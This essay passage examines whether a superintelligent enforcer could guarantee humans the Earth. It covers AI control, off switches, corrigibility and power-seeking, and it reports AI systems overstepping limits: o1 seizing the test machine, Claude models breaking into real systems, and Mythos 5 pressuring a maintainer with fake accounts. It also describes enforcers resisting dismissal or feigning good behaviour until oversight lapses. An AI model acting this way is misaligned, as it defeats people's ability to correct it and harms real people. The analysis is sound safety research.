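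A human reserve asks for much less than this, since 0.01% of the Solar System's mass would be about 33 Earths.

But an enforcer that simply maximised wellbeing would still take the one Earth that the residents wanted. The outsiders' enormous wealth elsewhere does not make the next quadrillion happy lives worth any less to a utilitarian, and the humans would be using resources that could support those lives. Shulman and Bostrom write that if everyone complied perfectly, simple utilitarianism would have us hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They prefer the split because we might be wrong about morality, people hold different moral views, and a compromise avoids conflict. The last reason no longer applies once one side cannot fight. An enforcer would go on sparing the Earth only if it remained unsure that utilitarianism was right,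 or gave weight to the views of people who rejected it.

Impartiality can also mean applying the same rules to everyone. Many moral theories allow people to keep what they own even if others would benefit more from it, and forbid third parties from redistributing it. An enforcer that protected property impartially would protect the residents' ownership of the Earth just as it would protect a digital mind's ownership of an asteroid. This is a decent defence of the reserve, but it works only if the original division was fair.

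It would also come under pressure from principles that most people now accept. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds can copy themselves and each copy has an equal claim, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. If each copy also has an equal vote, the copies can outvote humans and rewrite the property laws. Dalrymple's night watchman has a similar weakness if its citizens include AIs. A trillion new minds without their baseline of resources would bring U below zero, and the Earth would be one source of the resources they lacked.

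The remedy is to limit reproduction, as Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space would. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not be unfair. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with all their copies.

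### A special commitment

Even with births under control, a reserve for biological humans would treat biological and digital minds differently. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Under this principle, a resident's exact digital copy would matter as much as the resident. They ask whether favouring humans over such minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy, and think anyone tempted by that view should look hard at the history of similar ones.

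Equal status does not always require equal treatment. A rule barring from the Earth any mind that can copy itself in seconds, or think a thousand times faster than its neighbours, would apply to enhanced humans as well as to AIs, and it has an obvious purpose. But by the same reasoning, the reserve should perhaps admit a digital mind that ran at human speed, had a single body and could not copy itself. Many supporters of a reserve would not want that neighbour. They would need another reason to keep it out, such as loyalty to their own community, and Shulman and Bostrom note that such loyalty might extend to an AI that had worked in the community for years.

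Shulman and Bostrom find a better precedent in the way societies look after minorities whose support is expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Someone can think that a rhino should keep its grassland without believing that it matters more than a person. The new minds could also help to uphold the arrangement if their makers designed most of them to be happy and to want it to last. Shulman and Bostrom think this might be permissible, since a programmer has to give a mind some preferences, but they worry about engineering anyone's agreement in advance. That concern applies less strongly if the minds have good lives and give up almost nothing.

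An enforcer could give everyone a fair share of resources and still take the Earth apart. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. If that includes a septillion star systems, each person would get at least a billion. As a home, the planet wastes most of its matter, since people use only a thin layer at the surface and the rest does little except provide gravity. An impartial enforcer might offer the residents a far larger habitat with the same weather, and regard anyone who refused as unreasonable.

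So the enforcer would probably need a commitment to this particular planet and these particular people. That commitment could be a promise. Many moral theories give weight to a promise even when breaking it would do more good, and making one to humans doesn't imply that they are worth more than anyone else. The enforcer's makers would have to decide whether the promise had exceptions, for instance if a trillion minds would die unless they could use the Earth for a year. They would also have to decide whether the residents could release the enforcer from it, which would give the outsider with the good argument a reason to keep trying to persuade them.

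## How the enforcer could be kept from ruling

An enforcer that kept its promise about the Earth could still govern the residents in every other respect. Members of a mailing list argued about this on the evening of 15 March 2001, after Worley (2001) complained in *Sysop vs. Liberty* that he would own his tiny robots and the computers they built for him, but the Sysop could still stop him from using them as he liked. He said he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safely in a cage. He admitted that either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

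Yudkowsky answered with what he called his Standing Challenge. Critics had to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would prevent. Full control of their own robots didn't count, because they had to say what they wanted the robots for.

Robert Bradbury proposed making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours. She would falsely remember having agreed to this. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse, but he wasn't sure, because there might be a woman who had decided, freely and without any false beliefs, that she would not mind if someone copied her, altered the copy and then erased it. In that case he saw nothing wrong with it. Justin Corwin wanted to run a game theory experiment on simulated minds of about human intelligence. Most of them would get hurt, and he would erase them all at the end. Yudkowsky told him he would have to use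 a simulation too coarse to contain any real people.

These are reasonable answers, but the challenge is almost impossible for a critic to win, because Yudkowsky can say that nobody should be able to do the harmful things a critic names and that a Sysop would allow the harmless ones. A contributor called Emlyn objected that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far people expected it to decide correctly, but his critics doubted that it would.

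Jim Fehlinger pointed out that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients that might conspire against it, so it would have to keep growing for as long as they did, perhaps forever. Over that time it might change in a way nobody had foreseen. He asked whether one person could leave for a universe of their own, whether two friends could go together, and whether all the clients could unanimously decide to leave the Sysop behind.

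Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the Sysop to stop, but that it would give up the role if it decided that a Sysop was no longer best for people. He added that if the arrangement broke down so badly that people would otherwise go extinct, anyone could leave in a lifeboat without a Sysop. He did not answer the three questions separately.

His reply to Corwin, who had asked why he couldn't just run away, suggests the answer in ordinary times. A starship needs matter, and all the matter in the Solar System would already be part of the Sysop's domain, as would anything the travellers built at Alpha Centauri. He thought unmodified biological bodies could probably be free of the Sysop. This would be some comfort to people on a reserve, although their tools and houses would not be free of it.

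A Sysop might prevent at least one thing that people might reasonably want to do, which is to dismiss it. Even if everyone alive wanted it to go, it would go only if it agreed.

### Whether power would corrupt it

Yudkowsky was not very worried about this, because he thought power corrupts only humans. In March 2000 a critic told him that rule by a godlike machine didn't look stable from a monkey's point of view. "How fortunate that the Sysop is not a monkey," Yudkowsky replied. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that people fear power because they live among humans, who have an innate tendency to abuse it. Evolution produced that tendency for specific reasons, and he saw no reason to expect it in minds generally. He concluded that a Friendly AI should acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could, but strictly on the condition that only humans are corruptible.

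Yudkowsky explained how power corrupts people in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a 2008 blog post. A revolutionary may sincerely believe that he would rule better than the present chief. Once in charge, he starts to favour himself, because his ancestors who did that left more descendants. People who know this should refuse to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it seems obvious that the tribe would benefit. He argued that a Friendly AI would not need such a rule, because for power to corrupt it "would be like it starting to bleed red blood".

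This is plausible for an AI designed from scratch, which is what he had in mind. It is less convincing for one that learns from human writing, because people have written a great deal about wanting and enjoying power, and the AI might pick up that desire without having evolved it.

An agent can also hold on to power because power is useful. Suppose an AI's future could end in ten ways, and somebody has switched it off in only one of them. If its goals ranked the endings at random, there would be a 90% chance that the top-ranked ending was one in which it is still running. With 1,000 endings, and still only one in which it is switched off, the chance would be 99.9%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 that develop this idea much more carefully. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different goals will find the same few things useful and so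 will pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, still less that they will do so until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

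He also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weak evidence of what a model with real power would do. The argument about the bank is better, because an AI's makers will not choose its goals at random.

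Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its ultimate goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An enforcer would have such power from the start.

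An enforcer would also differ from Thorstad's bank robber in its motives. The robber hurts people for his own gain, whereas an enforcer might refuse to resign because it wanted to protect people. Suppose it estimated the chance of losing the Earth over the next century at 1% if it stayed and 2% if it were replaced. It could share all of Thorstad's scruples about harming others and still conclude that it ought to stay. So even if Yudkowsky is completely right about corruption, people might be unable to remove the enforcer. To step down willingly, it would have to value people's right to dismiss it more than the extra safety it thought it could provide.

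### Why a border guard has to govern

People would have less reason to dismiss an enforcer that did very little. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought a state was legitimate only if it protected people's rights of life, liberty, property and contract and did nothing else.

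Nozick began with people who have no state and hire private agencies to protect them. Sooner or later the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick thought this could end in three ways. One agency might win the fights and take the other's clients. Each might win near its own base, and they would divide the territory. Or they might be evenly matched, get tired of fighting, and agree to let a third party judge their disputes. In all three cases, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under a single system of justice, although nobody planned it.

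He thought protection was unlike most products, such as cars, because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. Even the second-best bodyguard is not much use against the best one.

The agencies in this story only wanted to guard their clients, and they ended up running courts. The enforcer of a reserve would also end up acting as a court. Suppose a ship arrives carrying a man who says he was born on Earth, left 40 years ago, and has never enhanced himself. His sister says he has. The enforcer has to settle the dispute before it can decide whether to let him land. Or suppose a company builds solar collectors that dim the Earth's daylight by 0.1%. The enforcer has to decide whether this is an attack, and if it isn't, how much dimming would be. If someone reports that a neighbour is building an outlawed AI in the cellar, the enforcer has to find out whether the report is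 true.

A court does the first of these jobs, a legislature the second and the police the third. An ordinary border guard can leave them to the government that employs him. The enforcer could also take instructions from a human government, but only for as long as it chose to, and humans would struggle to check the evidence it gave them. Restricting the enforcer to the border would keep it out of people's marriages and schools, but it would still be a government. It would also judge any dispute people had with it, unless somebody else had the power to do so.

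### Leaving, waiting and voting

There are several proposals for limiting such a power. For each, it helps to ask who could overrule the enforcer and what would happen if it refused to comply.

Fehlinger's questions were about a right to leave. Such a right can restrain a ruler who needs subjects, since a king loses taxes and soldiers when his peasants leave. The enforcer would need neither, so it would lose nothing if everyone left. Leaving would also deprive residents of the home that the reserve was supposed to guarantee, and if the enforcer was a singleton, they would still be under its rule wherever they went.

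Someone would also have to administer the right to leave. Nozick hoped that a minimal state could oversee many different communities whose members were free to leave. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that, to guarantee a right of exit, the state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities with little to spare, and decide on the terms of exit. On a reserve, the enforcer would have to decide whether a 12-year-old could leave against her parents' wishes, and whether a farmer's son could take his share of the farm with him. The right to leave would protect people from a bad village or family much better than from the enforcer, because nobody could open the border if the enforcer closed it.

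A fixed time limit, such as the AI Nanny's 200 years, requires people only to wait. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky also hoped for a temporary breathing space in which humanity could grow up, though he set no time limit. But the enforcer would be as powerful as ever when its time ran out. If it wanted to protect the Earth and thought the Earth was still in danger, it would consider the limit a mistake by its makers, and nobody could make it leave.

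The makers might try to solve this by giving it goals that end on the same day, so that it cares about protecting the Earth for 200 years and about nothing afterwards. It would then have no reason to stay, but also no reason to leave the Earth in good condition, and it might use up all the planet's defences to make the final year slightly safer. Outsiders who lived for thousands of years would also know the date and could wait for it.

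A veto would let a majority of humans stop the enforcer at any time. But the enforcer would know far more than the voters about any threat, so they would have to rely mostly on what it told them. If it predicted their votes instead of counting them, as Goertzel's nanny would, it wouldn't have to hold a vote. And if it ignored the result of a vote, the voters could do little to enforce it.

A majority can also be wrong or cruel. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might care much about being good, even after his process had worked out what everyone would want if they were wiser. The other 80% might then take away the minority's say, or let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He still thought the programmers should not block these outcomes in advance, because that would amount to taking over the world themselves. On a reserve, it would also matter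 who could vote. Outsiders would soon outnumber the residents if they were allowed to vote, but if only residents could vote, they could veto protections for the digital minds in their own cellars.

### One last look before it starts

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes a "Last Judge" who would decide whether to go ahead before the AI had any power. The programmers would choose somebody tolerant and broad-minded to look at the future that the AI expected to bring about, and the Judge could only approve or reject it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. A programmer who adjusted the outcome would be imposing his own wishes on everybody, but cancelling the project would leave humanity no worse off than before.

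This has an advantage over the other proposals, because a machine that has not yet started cannot easily refuse. But the Judge would see only the AI's own forecast, and the AI could choose what to show in order to win approval. The Judge might well also reject a good future. Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, and he thought that if he wrote down ten of the moral questions a Judge might face, he would get at least one wrong.

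A Last Judge is a good check only on programmers who are already likely to succeed. Suppose the Judge rejects 90% of bad designs and, being easily shocked, 20% of good ones. If one design in ten is bad, only about 1.4% of the designs the Judge approves will be bad. If nine in ten are bad, 53% of those approved will be. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers about three tries, because he thought anyone who needed more was incompetent. When nine designs in ten are bad, a single try has a 9% chance of putting a bad AI in charge, and three tries have a 23% chance.

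After the Judge says yes, there is no further check. Yudkowsky thought the programmers eventually had to set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no special role after that. A Judge who changed their mind a week later would have no more power over the AI than anyone else.

### Rules and rivals

Public rules would at least let people know what to expect. Yudkowsky hoped for a small set of background rules that anyone could learn in a reasonable time, which would seem more like laws of nature than regulations. He thought this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system. But he didn't want the programmers to write the rules. He expected that if he tried to list ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

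If an enforcer broke a promise never to enter a house without a warrant, everyone would know. That knowledge helps against a human ruler, whose officials may refuse to obey, but an enforcer that did all the work itself would have no officials. Short rules also need a lot of interpretation, and people would want to know how the enforcer had reached its decisions. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy. That may be good advice for a moral teacher, but an enforcer acting as a court should explain its decisions.

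Of these safeguards, only dividing the enforcer's powers among several AIs provides anything strong enough to overrule the enforcer. Suppose there are three AIs, each with an independent 1% chance of going bad. The designers have to decide how many must agree before any of them uses force.

| AIs that must agree | Chance that bad AIs could attack the residents | Chance that bad AIs could block a defence |
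|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of the three AIs to agree is about 30 times safer, on both counts, than relying on a single AI with a 1% chance of going bad. Most of that benefit depends on the three going bad independently. If they were copies of one design and always went bad together, every figure in the table would be 1%.

A voting rule would not restrain an AI that held all the weapons either. Any two of the three AIs would have to be able to defeat the third, and all three would have to prefer keeping the agreement to fighting. Nozick's three endings apply here too, since the AIs might fight until one of them ruled, divide the planet between them, or accept a common system of judgment. The designers would be hoping for the common system. Even then, only the other AIs could overrule an AI, and the residents could not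 overrule the three together. On Sparrow's view, the residents would still have a master, although it would behave better.

### A forbidden project in a private house

Suppose the reserve has two billion homes, and in ten of them somebody is secretly building an AI that could become a rival to the enforcer. The enforcer has a test, based on things like electricity use and network traffic, that spots every forbidden project but also wrongly flags one innocent home in a thousand. Testing every home would mean watching everybody, and it would flag about two million innocent households along with the ten guilty ones. If the enforcer then searched every flagged home, only about one search in 200,000 would find a forbidden project.

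The enforcer would do much better to start with the hardware. If only one home in 10,000 had enough advanced chips for such a project, it could ignore the rest and test 200,000 homes. It would then flag about 200 innocent households and the ten guilty ones, so roughly one search in 21 would find a project. It could send in Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which forgets whatever it sees, and nearly everyone on the reserve would keep their privacy.

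This would take a register of every advanced chip on Earth, and the enforcer would have to test more places as the technology improved. If better methods meant that one home in ten had enough chips to build a rival, the enforcer would have to test 200 million homes and would wrongly flag 200,000 of them.

The residents might also insist that a human jury approve each search. This would usually work well, but sooner or later a jury would refuse a search when the enforcer was nearly certain it had found a rival. If the enforcer had to obey, everyone could lose the reserve because of one jury's mistake. The enforcer's makers would therefore be tempted to let it act without permission in an emergency. It would usually have to decide what counted as an emergency, because it would be the first to know, so the jury would control only the searches that mattered least.

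The woman whose house the enforcer searched might have been building an AI and insist that it was safe. She might be right but unable to prove it. Nozick faced a similar problem with the small agencies that his dominant agency shuts down because it doesn't trust their methods. He thought the dominant agency should compensate the people it stopped from enforcing their own rights. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that he never considered what it would owe to agencies that were reliable but had not proved it well enough. Varden (2009), in *Nozick’s Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot make up for infringing people's procedural rights when they never consented to the arrangement.

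The enforcer could easily afford to give the woman a new house and a large income. She might still feel she deserved a hearing from somebody other than the machine that had accused her. A human judge could give her one and order the enforcer to return her computer. The enforcer would do so if it respected the court, but otherwise the judge could not force it to.

### Strong enough to guard, weak enough to dismiss

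All these proposals face the same difficulty. Let E be the enforcer's strength, R the strength of the most powerful alliance of rivals, and H the strength of the people who might want to dismiss the enforcer. The enforcer can guard the border only if E > R, and people can dismiss it by force only if H > E. If both are true, then H > R, so people could defeat the rivals themselves and never needed an enforcer.

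An enforcer can be very strong and still have one deliberate weakness. Its makers could build in an off switch and divide control of it among 100 residents, but they would have to choose how many must agree to use it. If ten are enough, an outsider who wants the Earth undefended has to bribe or deceive only ten people. If it takes 90, outsiders will find the switch much harder to use, but an enforcer that wants to stay in power has to win over only 11. A number in the middle would be a sensible compromise, but it would not be very safe against either danger, because both the outsiders and the enforcer would be much better at persuasion than any of the residents.

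Turning the enforcer off would also leave the Earth unguarded. The residents would be much more willing to use the switch if they kept a second enforcer ready to take over. But the first enforcer would then have to tolerate a machine about as strong as itself on Earth, even though its main job would be to stop anyone from building one.

An enforcer able to outthink every outsider could probably also disable its off switch, or ensure that nobody wanted to use it. The switch would work only if the enforcer wanted people to be able to turn it off, even when it was sure they were making a mistake.

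## Does the guarantee depend on solving alignment first?

An enforcer that wanted people to be able to turn it off would already be aligned in one important way, and its makers would have to achieve that before they switched it on. The rest of its values seem to raise the same difficulty. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An enforcer can guarantee the reserve only if it can defeat every rival, and every alliance of rivals, that might want the Earth.
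2. Unenhanced humans could not correct such an enforcer against its will, and any outsider strong enough to correct it could also take the Earth.
3. An enforcer will not willingly give up its values, even if its makers come to think them mistaken.
4. So any serious flaw in its values on the day it takes power will last as long as it does.
5. So the guarantee is only as good as the makers' success at alignment before that day.

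Premise 3 needs defence because people do change their values. But an enforcer that wants to protect farmland has a reason to refuse a change that would make it protect forests instead, because it can foresee that the farmland would suffer. It would correct a false belief about the weather, since that would help it protect the farmland. Flaws in its goals can therefore last, because the enforcer doesn't regard them as flaws.

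Making the enforcer stronger does not make its values more likely to be right. If its makers have an 80% chance of getting its values right, the reserve has an 80% chance of surviving under an enforcer that always beats its rivals, and a 76% chance under one that beats them 95% of the time. Once the enforcer is fairly strong, most of the remaining risk comes from its values.

### An enforcer that accepts correction

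The makers could try to build an enforcer for which premise 3 is false. A corrigible enforcer, one that willingly accepts correction, could be stronger than every rival and still let people repair it.

The guardian's builders would still have to solve part of the alignment problem first, though perhaps a smaller part. If they gave the guardian a lasting willingness to be corrected, they could leave many of its other values for later, but a mistake in that trait would be as permanent as any other. For example, a guardian that accepted correction only from well-informed people could reject any correction by deciding that its critics were badly informed.

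A corrigible enforcer also answers to whoever has the authority to correct it, and a few people might have seized that authority. In a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov writes that aligning a superintelligence with weaker beings is more about sharing their interests than following their intentions, because weaker beings are unreliable and their intentions are not robust.

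Even so, corrigibility might be worth having for a while. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enforcer starts with a serious flaw, a 50% chance that a hidden flaw is discovered in any ten years, and a 0.1% chance each year that somebody misuses the power to correct the enforcer. If its makers gave up that power on the first day, they would face the full 10% risk. If they kept it for 28 years, the risk from an undiscovered flaw would fall to about 1.4%, while the risk of misuse would reach about 2.8%. After that, keeping the power would add more risk than it removed.

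The total of about 4% is much better than 10%, but still high for something called a guarantee. The plan also requires flaws to become apparent before they do lasting damage. An enforcer that disagreed with its makers and knew about the 28 years could behave well until that time was over.

### A weaker guardian first

Goertzel wanted his nanny to give people more time, and Nesov thinks something similar might happen without anyone planning it. He expects the first AIs that can develop technology without human help to transform the world, even if they are not much more intelligent than the cleverest people. This is because they think faster, copy themselves easily, and can merge what many copies have learned into one mind. As they became saner than humans, they might see that a superintelligence nobody knew how to align would threaten them as much as anyone. If enough of them saw this, they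 might impose a lasting pause on building one, perhaps for decades.

These AIs would be acting in their own interest, so they would not need to care much about humans. But Nesov does not present the pause as safe for humanity. The AIs would have the advantage in a conflict with humans, and people would be handing them control anyway. A reckless company might build a superintelligence before the pause began. If the AIs solved alignment, they might align the superintelligence with their own interests and leave out humanity's. One reader thought the AIs would not pause at all, and expected any true AI to want faster progress.

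People would do better with a weak guardian that they had chosen and could still overrule. Once superintelligences exist, an enforcer strong enough to hold them off is too strong for people to dismiss. Before then, the most powerful rival is a company or government with many data centres, and the rest of humanity acting together is stronger than any such rival. An AI could be useful for finding secret projects and still be weak enough for governments to switch off if it went wrong.

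The argument's first two premises do not apply to a weak guardian like this, so its makers would not need to get everything right. But it would protect the Earth only until somebody built a superintelligence. The Earth would then need a stronger guardian with the right values. People would therefore still have to solve alignment, though they could do it later.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

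The makers might not need to solve alignment completely. If most AIs would leave humans the Earth anyway, because they would lose almost nothing by doing so, then few flaws in an enforcer's values would be serious.

Yudkowsky attacked a crude version of this idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a hole so that daylight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who was worth $170 billion at the time, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't send you the money unless he wanted to.

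This narrow point is correct. The Solar System is so large that sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a small share of its resources, but that doesn't make anybody want to spare it. Yudkowsky added that an AI that did want to keep humans alive would hardly need a large Solar System, because human bodies could run on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky also explained why he doesn't expect superintelligences to stop after collecting a little sunlight. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model by asking it to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found another fault that let it control the machine running the test, and started the software with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky thinks that this persistence comes with the ability to solve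 hard problems, and that a company that accidentally built a lazy AI would replace it with a more profitable one.

Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, which is around 0.06% of his wealth. That percentage is more than a million times the fraction of its income that the superintelligence would have to give up. Another pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, not for a gift. Arnault chooses his own charities, so these replies don't make the crude argument work, but they do suggest that an AI with even a very weak wish to keep humans alive would accept the loss.

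The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems with human feedback, had made the case for slight concern in much more detail. He was replying to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had argued that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them, because it could use the energy in the Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's, and because it would not want to leave people free to build a second superintelligence.

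Christiano objected that Soares had not estimated how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable while it built up its industry might delay it by about a month. Because these gains would be so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more.

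He thought such preferences were quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and there are many ways it could care a little about the civilisation that created it.

Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of this and answered Soares's worry about a second superintelligence. He argued that several superintelligent police AIs for every human would not use much energy compared with what the humans need to live. If he is right, an AI that wanted to keep people on a reserve could, with very little energy, stop them from building a rival, and would not have to kill them to be safe.

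Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, for three main reasons. AIs at war with one another might need to grow quickly or take resources from humans. Weak AIs might kill people during the takeover, for instance by carrying out threats. And some AIs might have goals other than gaining resources that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

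War between AIs is the most worrying of these for a reserve. An AI that has the universe to itself loses very little by waiting a month. But if two rivals each double their industry every month, one that holds back for a month to protect the Earth's climate ends up half the size of the other. An AI could sincerely care about humans and still decide that sparing them was too dangerous. Slight concern for humans would therefore protect them much better in an AI that has already won than in one that is still fighting.

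Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern for humans is any easier to produce than full alignment. In an interview, *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare us. But he compared this to a computer that runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

The comparison is good if people have to write an AI's concern for humans from scratch. It is less convincing for AIs that learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might pick up a rough copy of many human concerns at once, as Nesov hopes. Many people care about whales even though nobody designed them to.

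But a rough copy might be aimed at slightly the wrong thing. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, and then build an improved version in place of existing people. He pointed out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. People liked wolves enough to keep some of them for thousands of years, but bred many of their descendants into very different animals, such as pugs.

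Even an AI that cared about actual humans might not leave them the Earth, because feeding them requires giving up far less than a whole planet. An AI that cared enough to feed everyone, but not enough to give up the planet, would keep them alive in a compact habitat and use the Earth for something else.

Nesov also discusses options that would take even fewer resources. The AI might turn everyone into digital records and rebuild them when it was more convenient. To use even less, it could let everyone die, then restart humanity from genetic data and the contents of the internet. Nesov says this would kill the people now living, but he thinks it would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, which need not contain any biological humans.

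The outcome seems less fragile than one reader of his essay claimed. The reader argued that AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But an AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans and one willing to devote a hundredth differ by a factor of ten million, and both could leave the Earth alone within those limits.

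An AI's slight concern for humans gives them a reasonable hope of surviving a failure of alignment, especially if a single AI ends up in control. It gives them much less reason to expect a planet of their own, and almost none to expect a say in what happens to it. Guaranteeing people a planet and a say in its future would still require an AI that cares about this particular arrangement.

### How long an AI could keep its goals

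Slight concern or a promise would also have to last. Human institutions rarely keep the same aims for more than a few centuries, partly because their members die and the next generation wants something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this limit, because an institution run by AIs could keep detailed goals, and pursue them competently, for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

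AIs don't age, and a computer can copy them exactly. Suppose a billion bits describe an enforcer's goals, and each bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping each day. With a single copy, one bit would change per day on average, and after a few thousand years the goals might be unrecognisable.

Now suppose the enforcer keeps three copies in different places. Every day it compares them and corrects any bit in one copy that differs from the other two. An error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies on the same day, which would happen about once in 900,000 years. With five copies, the same bit would have to flip in three on the same day, which would happen about once in 270 trillion years. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent, so a virus that infected all five would defeat the system.

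Keeping the data intact is easier than ensuring that the enforcer keeps interpreting it the same way as its knowledge and abilities change. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest storing complete minds as well as written rules. If the enforcer faced a question its makers never considered, it could start a fresh copy of a mind from the founding period, explain the situation, and ask what to do. It could also use fresh copies to check whether its later versions had drifted. Such an institution would need enough power to prevent outside threats, and an enforcer that could guarantee a reserve would have that power.

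For a reserve, this is very encouraging if the goals are right. But error correction only compares the copies with one another, so it can't detect a mistake the makers wrote into the original. Suppose the makers define a human as someone with less than 1% of their genes edited. Three thousand years later, a new disease appears, and the residents have to edit 2% of their genes to survive it. The enforcer compares its five copies, finds that they match, and starts treating the residents as intruders. A fresh copy of a founder's mind might spot the mistake, but only if the founder didn't make the same one.

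The makers could lock in a procedure for revising the rules and leave most of the rules open. This is probably wiser, since people find it easier to agree on how to settle questions than on the answers. But the enforcer would preserve the procedure just as faithfully, including any mistake about who takes part or how much agreement it requires. A flawed enforcer could keep the same flaw for longer than the Sun will shine, so Premise 4 is stronger than it first appears.

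### Alignment at the end of 2026

Nobody can yet align an AI reliably enough for this. Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It also lists reasons why it might be wrong. The models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as it makes them larger.

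METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

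METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to an enforcer, which would have to be the most capable AI in existence. METR's later findings suggest that the reassurance may not last long for ordinary models either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

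Some models have already done serious things that nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as bad. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

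Confusion is a weaker excuse for a later incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

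In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

That gap bears on the hope that AIs will pick up concern for people from human writing. Mythos 5 had learned enough about ethics to recognise the harm, but this often didn't change what it did while pursuing a goal. Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, in which the model refused to give people tumours for the sake of research, may therefore show less about how AIs behave than it seems to. The newer Claude models that the institute tried attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

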